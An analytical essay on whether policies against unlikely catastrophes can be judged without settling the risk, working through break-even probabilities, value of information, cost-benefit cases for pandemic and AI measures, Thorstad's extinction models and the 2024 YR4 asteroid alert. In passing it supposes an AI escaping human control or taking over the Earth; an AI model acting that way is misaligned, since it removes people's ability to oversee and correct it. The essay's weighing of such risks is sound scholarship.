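# Whether a policy against an unlikely catastrophe can be judged without settling whether the risk is real

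## The claim that a policy can be judged apart from the risk

Governments sometimes receive advice to prepare for a catastrophe that nobody has lived through and that may never happen, such as an asteroid strike, an accident in a particle collider, or the escape of an artificial intelligence (AI) from human control. Debate about such advice tends to stall over whether the danger is real. One popular response is to leave that question open and judge the proposed policies only on their practical merits, as a sensible person might judge a plan for asteroid defence without expecting an asteroid. How well this works depends on the policy and on what it means to judge one.

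Suppose an astronomer warns that a large asteroid may strike the Earth. She wants the government to store food against failed harvests, pay for a telescope survey to find and track asteroids, and keep a system ready to deflect one. A minister who does not believe the warning can still have a view on each proposal. He likes the food reserve because harvests fail for other reasons too. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, gives him some support. It lists self-sufficiency, especially in food, among the traits that help most often across dangers as different as nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics. He might accept the survey as a way to find out whether the astronomer is right. He rejects the deflection system because it will go unused if no asteroid is coming.

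The minister has three opinions, but his opinion of the deflection system comes directly from his doubt about the warning. The astronomer knows the same facts about the system and wants to build it.

Her warning is a *risk claim*, a statement that a certain catastrophe may happen, with its premises, its probability and the way it would come about. The *separation claim* is the thesis that one can judge a policy answering a risk claim without first settling whether the risk claim is right. People assert it in three strengths:

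- (a) A real risk does not make a proposed policy good.
- (b) A policy can be good although the risk claim is false.
- (c) One can fully rank the policies with no view of the probability.

Hardly anyone would deny claims (a) and (b) once they are spelled out. Claim (c) is contested, and an example that supports (a) or (b) does not support (c).

People can agree that a risk is real and still disagree about the policy. The risk consultant Peter Sandman found this in the mid-1980s, when he campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons. As Sandman (2016) recalls in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, many in his audience agreed that the arms race might end in mass extinction, but they rejected the freeze because they thought it would hand the world to the Soviet Union, which frightened them more. People alarmed about AI disagree in a similar way. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global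 pause in AI development but objects to a strategy that rests mainly on "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, shares the fear but finds many of Alexander's arguments against the strategy poor, while granting that the two positions are closer in practice than they seem. Even in planetary defence, where scientists understand the danger comparatively well, Schmidt (2024), in *Responsibility to defend Earth as a core principle*, finds that states have reached no real consensus on the need to act or on the means. A response can also do damage of its own. Cremer and Kemp, in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, call this "response risk" and argue that the academic study of human extinction carries a high level of it.

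A higher risk can even make a policy against it less valuable. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this holds across a range of assumptions. Much of the value of preventing extinction lies in the future that people would then have, and that future is short in a very dangerous world. If the chance of extinction is one in five every century, people who survive this century can expect about five more, compared with about a thousand more if the chance is one in a thousand. A policy that reduces this century's risk by the same small amount is therefore worth far less in the more dangerous world.

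The food reserve illustrates (b), and real cases are easy to find. Sandman remarks that people who like strong regulation and dislike high consumption would welcome the usual remedies for climate change even if the climate were not changing. The computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses the risk claim in the title of *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, yet he still wants a small group of AI companies to change how they work.

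Claim (c) requires much more. Suppose the treasury can afford only one of the astronomer's proposals. The minister ranks the food reserve first. The astronomer may well rank deflection first, although they agree on what each policy costs and what it does. They disagree only about the chance of an impact, and that is enough to reverse the ranking. The chance would not matter if one policy were best whether or not the impact happened, but there may be no such policy.

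Limited resources make it hard to judge a policy without some view of how likely the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that governments must prioritise and do not worry much about alien invasions. Nobody has measured the chance of an alien invasion, so governments that neglect it because they think the chance is tiny are already making a judgement about probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that governance cannot rest on probabilistic assessment alone, because the probability is indeterminate, but also that regulators need better evidence about the risk to allocate their limited resources rationally.

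*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) counts more strongly against judging a policy apart from the risk. It cites an international summit, more than $600 million in funding for a single organisation and a Californian bill as signs of official and philanthropic concern about AI, and argues that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument for the risk. That standard is fair for a policy like the deflection system, which has no other use, but too demanding for the food reserve, which does have other uses.

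### What the doubt may be about

"Whether the risk is real" runs together several questions, and a policy may depend on one of them while leaving the others open.

Some risk claims rest on a metaphysical premise. A warning that somebody may switch off the simulation we live in assumes that we live in one, while the asteroid warning makes no assumption of that sort. Warnings about AI can seem to rest on such a premise too. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recounts that he used to argue that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. But a rule requiring companies to test how their systems behave can leave open whether the systems want anything.

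The probability of the catastrophe and the size of the loss are separate matters. Scientists know the chance of a large asteroid impact much better than they know what it would do. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that some scholars think an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago would threaten human extinction, while others expect some populations to survive it. Whether the food reserve would help depends on which view is right, since it can help only if there are survivors to feed.

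Then there is the causal mechanism. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a formula that keeps these things apart:

R = H × E × V

Risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times the vulnerability of the exposed thing to that hazard. Benthall complains that with AI the exposure is enormous (every human life from some early date until the sun burns out), but nobody has said exactly what the hazard is. The word "AI" is too vague to identify it. People planning a food reserve can know much less about the hazard than people building a deflection system, who must know what they are deflecting.

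People who assign different probabilities to a catastrophe often disagree about how it would happen. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, and a sceptic to two independent questions: whether arguments for the danger have any testable content, and whether the story of an AI's escape is coherent. Their different forecasts follow from their answers. They therefore disagree partly about what counts as evidence, and arguing over a percentage would not bring them closer.

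### Expected value and where the probabilities come from

The standard way of combining a probability with a loss is *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For three outcomes with values u and probabilities p, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) writes it as

p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + p(x₃)·u(x₃)

and the usual rule is to choose the act for which the total is highest. Sandman has a handy illustration. One hazard kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country. Another has one chance in ten of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 at some point in the next decade. The second hazard's expected toll is 500 deaths over ten years, or 50 a year, so on this measure the two are equal, although the public will tolerate the first and not the second. Some philosophers side with the public. They object that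 the rule forbids giving extra weight to large disasters: it has to count a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death as worse than a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty.

Gowers applies the same arithmetic to AI. He says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he does not know how worried he ought to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The calculation requires the total risk to be at least 0.1%, since a policy cannot remove more risk than there is, even though it appears to support (c) by including no estimate of that total. It also requires a reason to think mathematicians could remove that much risk.

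A common view is that the probability of an event that can happen only once is a *degree of belief*. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan held this view in 1847, and later writers used bets to make it precise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. Your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If your price is 0.2, you believe in the event to degree 0.2. This definition is harder to apply to extinction, because the winner could not collect. Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of extinguishing humanity is a degree of belief. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes drily that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in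 2028. We can compare the two probabilities because both are degrees of belief, with no series of past cases to count.

Estimates of the risk from asteroids rest on measurements. Astronomers have identified the trajectories of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report an estimate, based on that work, of a 1 in 120,000 chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century. For engineered pathogens they can offer only judgements. One pair of researchers calls the likelihood of extinction from such pathogens "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. On AI, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 researchers, of whom between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on how the question was framed, gave at least a 10% probability to extinction or an equally bad outcome. In a 2024 survey of 1,580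 researchers, which Alexander (2026) cites in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half gave a probability of 10% or more. These surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of this sort far too unreliable to be useful.

A small, well-measured probability and an unknown one call for different responses, and people who say "there is no evidence for it" often confuse them. The minister has good reason to be calm about large impacts because the asteroid figure is small and well measured. He has no such reason when the probability is unknown, though the person warning him has no grounds to assume that it is large. Decision theorists call decisions "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are unavailable or only partly available. In practice the line is blurred. Strictly, only idealised dice and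 coins have known probabilities, but engineers can treat the failure rate of a well-tried component as known. For a new type of component, they have only experts' estimates, which they must keep revising.

A figure for a risk may also be just an assumption that nobody measured or believed. In 2016 *The Atlantic* reported that the average person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a road accident. Sandman traces the claim to a figure of 0.1% a year in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. Stern had only assumed the figure in order to discuss how to count future generations. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, presented it as an estimate, and the magazine based an article on it. The group later published a correction. Anyone who had used the 0.1% to calculate a policy's value would have got a definite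 answer with no evidence behind it.

Some philosophers hold that a person who knows nothing about how likely an event is should use a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0 to 1, or refuse to give any. Expected value then gives no single answer. With a range that wide, the deflection system could be anything from a complete waste of money to an extremely good purchase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities as one of the four main challenges to the theory that one should maximise expected utility (value on a scale of the chooser's preferences).

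This doesn't mean that governments must wait until scientists have accepted the risk claim. The encyclopedia's entry on risk distinguishes deciding which statements belong in the body of scientific knowledge from deciding which precautions to take, and the two decisions are unlikely to always need the same amount of evidence. Scientists guard mainly against false alarms. But if an airliner may have a serious engine defect, missing the defect would be much worse than a false alarm, so the airline delays the flight before anyone has established that the defect exists. This kind of separation is sound, but it is still far from (c), because the airline needed some reason to suspect the engine before delaying the flight.

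### Who relies on the separation claim

Sceptics of a risk use the separation claim to support or oppose policies without conceding that the risk is real. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker calls most of the extinction scenarios preposterous but grants that AI has real dangers. The claim also lets policy analysts make recommendations before the experts agree. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), for instance, urges governments to work from observable outcomes, including the harm that AI is already doing, and to set speculative scenarios aside. That is good advice for harms that recur, but not for a catastrophe that would leave governments no chance to act after its first observable outcome.

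Advocates who can defend a policy without relying on the risk gain allies who do not share their fears. Current Affairs, in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, objects to leaving AI in the hands of private companies "whether or not" it brings about our extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, seek common ground in another way. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, without longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Their argument drops that moral premise but still needs the probabilities, because a cost-benefit analysis of preventing a catastrophe depends on how likely it is.

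## How the probability of the catastrophe enters the calculation

The probability of the catastrophe matters much more to the case for some policies than for others, and simple algebra shows how much it matters for each.

Let C be the cost of a policy and L the loss that the catastrophe would cause, both in money. The catastrophe has probability p over the period that the policy covers. If it comes, the policy averts a share r of the loss. The policy may also have a *side benefit* B, which people get even if the catastrophe was never going to happen. The policy pays if

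B + p·r·L > C

Solving for p gives the *break-even probability*, above which the expected benefits exceed the cost:

p* = (C − B) / (r·L)

Calculating p* doesn't require an estimate of p, so people who disagree about p can calculate p* together and then check whether their own estimates are above or below it.

### The astronomer's three proposals

In this example, the food reserve, the telescope survey and the deflection system each cover a century. We assume that an impact would cost $100 trillion, the figure Boslough (2019) uses for a year of the world's economic output. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, so L is 100,000. The other numbers are invented.

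| Policy | Cost C | Side benefit B | Share of loss averted r | Break-even probability p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food reserve | 10 | 12 | any | below zero |
| Telescope survey | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0016% (1 in 62,500) |
| Deflection system | 50 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0625% (1 in 1,600) |

The reserve is worth 12 in ordinary bad harvests and costs 10, so its benefit exceeds its cost even if p, the probability of an asteroid strike, is zero. The minister and the astronomer can therefore both approve it without agreeing on p.

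The asteroid survey has some scientific value, but not enough to cover its cost, so it is worth funding only if the chance of an impact is at least 1 in 62,500. If the minister puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the astronomer puts it at 1 in 100, both should support the survey, and they don't need to settle whose estimate is closer to the truth. Their agreement still depends on their estimates, because both are above the threshold. A second minister who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000,000 should reject the survey, and to change his mind the astronomer would have to convince him that an impact is more likely than he thinks.

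The deflection system breaks even at 1 in 1,600, which lies between the two estimates. The astronomer should build it and the minister should not, although they agree on every number in the table. Here p decides. (If p* had come out above 1 in 100, both would have rejected the system, again without settling p.)

Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that officials who would rather not estimate p cannot avoid it, because doing nothing is also a choice. The economist Milton Friedman similarly argued that we can treat people who decline to quantify a risk as if they had put a number on it. But a choice usually implies only a range of probabilities. A government that accepts the table, buys the survey and turns down the deflection system is acting as if the chance of an impact were between 1 in 62,500 and 1 in 1,600, a range whose top is 39 times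 its bottom. So the argument shows that the government has taken a view of p, but that view can be very rough.

Phillips-Robins also notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. The test then becomes B > C, and only the food reserve passes it.

The break-even probability is only as reliable as the values of r and L used to calculate it. If the deflection system would avert only half as much of the loss, its p* doubles. The choice of L can matter even more. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. With that figure for L, the deflection system breaks even at about 1 in 9,600, just above the minister's estimate of 1 in 10,000. The astronomer Martin Rees went higher still when he told a newspaper that reducing the asteroid risk was worth $1 billion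 a year. Boslough reconstructs his calculation as an impact every few million years that kills a billion people, with each life valued at several million dollars and a decade of world output added for the recovery. Boslough doubts that anyone can price such losses objectively, since people value lives, cities and ecosystems so differently. Two people who agree on p can therefore still disagree about p*. A large enough L makes p* almost zero, and arguments that rely on such large losses have problems of their own.

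### Choosing between policies that both pay

A government that can afford only one of two worthwhile policies has to rank them, which is where claim (c), that one can fully rank the policies with no view of the probability, gets into trouble. Suppose the treasury can pay for either the survey or the deflection system this year. Their expected benefits minus their costs, in billions of dollars, are

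survey: 50,000p − 0.8

deflection system: 80,000p − 50

These are equal when p is about 0.16%, or 1 in 610. The survey is the better purchase below that point and the deflection system above it. At 0.1% the survey is ahead by 49.2 to 30, and at 1% the deflection system is ahead by 750 to 499.2. Both policies pass the break-even test at either probability, so the minister can't use that test alone to choose between them.

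The food reserve is worth its price whatever p is, but whether it is the best purchase still depends on p. Its guaranteed gain is only 2, so if the reserve would be useless after an impact, the survey becomes the better purchase once p exceeds about 1 in 18,000. The *opportunity cost* of a policy is the value of the best thing the same money could have bought instead. It can depend on p even when the policy is worth its price at any probability.

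The share r also depends on which other measures the government has already funded. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with an engineered pathogen. Suppose there is a 10% chance over a decade that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys humanity's long-term potential, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of the outbreak, and a network to detect new pathogens would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk. Once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point, so the original risk would have to be twice as high to justify the same cost. The astronomer's proposals overlap similarly, so adding up their separate benefits would count some of the same lives twice.

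### Paying to find out

The minister and the astronomer could pay for better evidence about p before deciding, instead of arguing about it. The survey is one way to get that evidence, and its value as information comes from the decisions it might change.

Suppose that the survey would find a dangerous asteroid in time in five cases out of eight, and that the government would then build the deflection system, which averts 80% of the loss. Five-eighths of 80% is one half, which is the r in the table. Let p be 1 in 5,000. Without the survey, the government builds nothing, because the deflection system is worth building only if the chance of an impact is at least 1 in 1,600. With the survey, there is a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. The government would then spend $50 billion to save $80,000 billion, a gain of $79,950 billion. Otherwise it builds nothing,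 as it would without the survey. The information is therefore worth $79,950 billion divided by 8,000, or about $10 billion, and the survey costs $1 billion.

The value of the survey's information depends on p. At one in a million it is $50 million, and the survey isn't worth its cost unless astronomers want it for other reasons. The value peaks at about $31 billion when p is 1 in 1,600, where the cases for and against building the system are evenly balanced. At higher probabilities the government would have built the system anyway, and the survey mainly shows when it can save the money. Above about 1 in 600 the information is worth nothing, because the survey would miss three in eight dangerous asteroids and the government would build even if it found no threat. Surveying first is therefore another policy with a break-even probability, even though it sounds neutral between the minister and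 the astronomer.

Astronomers have in fact carried out such a survey. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, prices it as the expected value of learning its results. The record of past impacts gave a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across would hit the Earth. NASA estimated in 1992 that such an impact could kill a quarter of the world's population, which Newberry takes as 1.9 billion people. The chance that early warning would avert those deaths is a placeholder of 1 in 20. The search had cost about $600 million. Dividing that by the expected number of lives saved gives

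$600 million / (1/5,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) ≈ $31,600 per life

American government programmes commonly value a life at around $9 million, so by their standards the search was a bargain. It compares less well with the most effective charities, which Newberry says can save a life for about $3,500. Whether the search was a good use of money depends on whether the money would otherwise have gone to government programmes or to these charities.

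The search found no large asteroid heading for Earth, and the estimated chance of an impact fell to 1 in 120,000, the figure that reassures the minister. Newberry calculates that finishing the search for another $1.2 billion would save lives at about $75,000 each. But Newberry assumes that the extra work could remove nearly all the remaining risk, and leaves out the 1 in 20 chance that a warning would help. Including that chance raises the cost to about $1.5 million a life. That is still below $9 million, but the same telescopes are much worse value when the risk is 24 times smaller.

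Newberry updated Jason Matheny's 2007 estimate for a hypothetical plan to detect every near-Earth asteroid and, if necessary, deflect it over the following century. Matheny included the costs and benefits of deflection, while Newberry prices only detection and leaves deflection to the placeholder. Both also considered impacts that might end humanity, for which the result depends mainly on the size of L. An asteroid at least ten kilometres across has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting Earth in a century, and Newberry assumes a 1% chance that such an impact would cause extinction. If humanity would otherwise have had 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth, the search cost about $18,000 per expected life saved. If our descendants would have filled the solar system, each dollar saved around 500 million lives in expectation. These results differ by a factor of about ten trillion, although both calculations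 use the same probability of impact.

Shulman and Thornley object to counting the lives of people in the far future and then comparing the cost per life saved with a threshold that governments set for ordinary health and safety spending. They cite Matheny's paper as an example. If governments funded everything that passed this test, they would spend more on preventing catastrophes than most of their citizens would accept.

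### A case that counts only ordinary benefits

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation, in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), gives no special weight to the far future. It starts from Toby Ord's probabilities for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% over a decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one in the next ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. *The Atlantic* made the same kind of comparison, but these probabilities are estimates that Ord actually holds. They are still judgements. Ord gets the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level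 AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms agreements and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and find it plausible, though they don't derive the figure, that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand.

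A catastrophe that kills five billion of nine billion people gives each American a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies base the value of a life on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays immediately and the benefits come only after ten years. Discounting the benefits at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. Both figures exceed the cost. With the assumptions they consider more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

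The prices people put on bicycle helmets and risky jobs are a shaky guide to how much they would want to avoid an event that would kill more than half of humanity, but they probably don't exaggerate it. The probabilities matter more. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.06 percentage points, and how hard that is depends on how much risk there is. A cut of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of 1.85%. If the package would remove the same share of whatever the true risk is, it breaks even when the risk over the century is about 11%, and it is not worth its cost if the risk is closer to 5%. On the more generous figures, it is worth its cost at a risk of about 1% a century. Shulman and Thornley remark that "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". That is fair on the generous figures, but on the cautious ones the value is high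 enough that serious people could dispute whether the risk exceeds it.

The total also combines very different kinds of spending. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion itemised would go on pandemics, and the case for this spending does not depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost each year, so even someone who thinks engineered plagues are a fantasy can support these measures.

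The AI measures would cost up to $10 billion. On the cautious valuation, their benefits would cover that cost if they lowered the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Anyone who accepts a figure near Ord's will think a reduction that small is easy to achieve, provided the research works. But someone who puts the entire risk from AI below 1 in 65,000 will conclude that the measures cannot reduce it enough to justify their cost.

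Leaving out the far future weakens Shulman and Thornley's case for refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Such refuges would save few people alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley suggest funding them only as far as citizens are willing to pay to help future generations, which would come to $1.65 billion a year at $5 per American. Leaving out the far future also keeps L small enough for p* to be useful. If the future has almost unlimited value, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would accept.

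### When a higher risk makes the future shorter

So far L has stayed fixed while p varied. But if L includes the whole future of humanity, it falls as p rises, because people in a more dangerous world have a shorter future to lose. *High risk, low reward* works out the consequences with a model that Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

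The model has three main assumptions. Every century of human life has the same value v. Every century carries the same risk p. And every catastrophe is extinction, after which there is nothing of value. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − p, the next with probability (1 − p)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − p) + v(1 − p)² + … = v(1 − p)/p

Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from p to (1 − f)p, and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f·p. If people survive, they have this century, worth v, and then face a future worth V, just as we do now. Together these are worth v + v(1 − p)/p, which simplifies to v/p. The value of the policy is therefore

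f·p × v/p = f·v

The probability cancels out, so halving a risk of 20% and halving a risk of 2% are each worth half a century of human life. In the break-even rule, f is the share r and the loss L is v/p, so a higher probability means a proportionately smaller loss. No policy that affects only this century can be worth more than v. A policy that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

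This makes it possible to judge a policy without estimating the risk, but only if the policy removes a known fraction of the risk, and that fraction may be hard to know without understanding the danger. If a policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, its value rises as the risk falls. One point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, and half a century when it is 2%. The probability therefore matters again, but in the opposite direction from the break-even rule. The title of Vanderbilt University's announcement, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), is misleading on this point. In the model, optimism about the risk makes reducing it more valuable, but no easier.

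Thorstad tries several ways of making the future more valuable, but in each one, assuming a high risk keeps the value of reducing it low. If a century's value is proportional to its place in the sequence, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century at a risk of 20% and fifty centuries at 0.2%. A policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk were 20%.

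The best reply is that the risk will not stay constant. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to manage them, but the risk will fall to a very low level if we get through the next few centuries. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century until the perilous period ends.

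| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The policy is worth a great deal if the dangerous period is short and the following period is very safe. Otherwise it is worth little more than the tenth of a century that the constant-risk model gives. Under the hypothesis, a higher p also makes the policy more valuable again, because a catastrophe would deprive people of a long, safe future whose length hardly depends on today's risk. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, the policy is worth 16 centuries when the present risk is 20%, but only about 2 when it is 2%.

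Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so fast. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how. Thorstad grants that a united world would care more about shared dangers than separate nations do. But several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments answer to by twenty at most, which is far too little. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. He models consumption as the source of the danger, while most pessimists fear new technology, and he assumes that societies divide their resources optimally. Some safety technology is also dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people from natural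 disasters, but Ord estimates this century's natural risk at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks combined. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop an AI able to take over the Earth.

These are good reasons to doubt any confident forecast of safety, but they are weaker objections if the time of perils only needs to be possible. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with an even chance that it will then fall to 0.1% for good or stay at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about ten centuries. Even if the chance of a fall is only 1%, the policy is worth three times as much as the constant-risk model implies. To get back to f·v, Thorstad would have to show that the fall is extremely unlikely, but he mostly argues that nobody has made a convincing case for it. He also sets aside an argument important to many of the people he is answering, namely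 that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control the other risks.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a published reply, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. It adds that a constant risk could be well below the 0.1% a year that Stern assumed, since the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year, humanity could expect about 1,000 more years, and at 0.01%, about 10,000. Someone who found the two figures equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, nearly all of it because the lower figure might be right. Questioning Stern's figure therefore helps the case for reducing the risk by making the risk smaller, as Thorstad said defenders of that case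 would have to do.

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing these risks is astronomically valuable, but accepts, citing Shulman and Thornley's work, that the argument does little against policies that are worth their cost to people alive today. For those policies, most of the loss is the deaths of people alive today. There are about eight billion of them however long the future is, so L does not shrink as p grows, and the original break-even rule applies.

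## What the asteroid and planetary-collision comparisons show

Planetary defence, the search for dangerous asteroids and comets and the preparations against them, depends at almost every step on estimates of how likely an impact is. It is an attractive comparison for anyone who wants to judge a policy apart from the risk, because most of its supporters don't expect an impact. But a person can doubt that an impact is coming and still have a fairly exact idea of how likely one is.

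### Where impact probabilities come from

For asteroids that nobody has found yet, astronomers extrapolate from the ones they know. Small asteroids greatly outnumber large ones, and the number N with a diameter above D roughly follows a power law:

N = k / Dᵇ

Figures from the philosopher Joel Marks allow a rough calculation. *The Worst Case* (Marks, 2022) puts the number of near-Earth objects at least 60 metres across at over a million. The object that exploded over Siberia in 1908 was about 60 metres across. *Heaven Can't Wait* (Marks, 2015) gives roughly 1,000 objects that are at least a kilometre across. The number therefore falls by a factor of about 1,000 as the diameter increases by a factor of about 17, which makes the exponent b about 2.5. Extrapolating to ten kilometres gives three or four objects.

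To turn a count of objects into a risk, we need the chance that an average one hits the Earth. The old estimate for kilometre-sized asteroids was 1 in 5,000 per century. Divided among a thousand of them, that is 1 in 5 million each. Three or four objects at those odds make about 1 in 1.4 million per century, close to the 1 in 1.5 million that Newberry uses for asteroids of ten kilometres and more. The agreement is encouraging, but there is little evidence to check the line against for asteroids this large. Marks suspects that the popular figure of one extinction-size impact every hundred million years rests on a single event, the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

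Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can estimate its chance of hitting the Earth. They measure its position against the stars on many nights, find the orbit that best fits the measurements, and work out how far the true orbit could differ from it, given the measurement errors. They then project the possible orbits forward to get a band of places where the asteroid may be on a future date. The impact probability is the share of the band that the Earth covers, weighted by how likely the asteroid is to be in each place.

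This explains why the probability often rises before it drops sharply. New measurements shrink the band. As long as the Earth is still inside, the Earth covers a growing share of the band, so the probability rises. If the band shrinks further and leaves the Earth outside, the probability drops to almost zero.

Planetary defence put surveys first because an asteroid has to be found before anyone can deflect it, and because decades of warning leave time to build whatever is needed. Marks quotes the planetary scientist Don Yeomans, whose three imperatives are "find them early, find them early, and… find them early".

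### The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had just passed the Earth. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and soon saw that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space institutions that grew out of a United Nations recommendation, tracked the risk. According to the minutes of its *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), the probability of an impact rose steadily and passed 1% on 27 January. Three centres calculated the probability separately and compared their results to make sure that the rise didn't come from one centre's software or one telescope's errors.

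Two days later IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) gave an impact probability of 1.3% and a likely size of 40 to 90 metres. An asteroid at the top of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The places at risk lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through South America and Africa to South Asia. IAWN said the probability might reach about 20% by April, but would more likely fall back below 1%.

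The network had no need to debate whether 1.3% was alarming enough to report. Space agencies had agreed on the thresholds in 2017, and SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* lists them. (SMPAG is the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which the agencies prepare for missions against asteroids.)

| Response | Probability above | Size above | Predicted impact |
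|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments and the public | 1% | 10 metres | any date |
| Begin preparations on the ground | 10% | 20 metres | within 20 years |
| Begin planning space missions | 1% | 50 metres | within 50 years |

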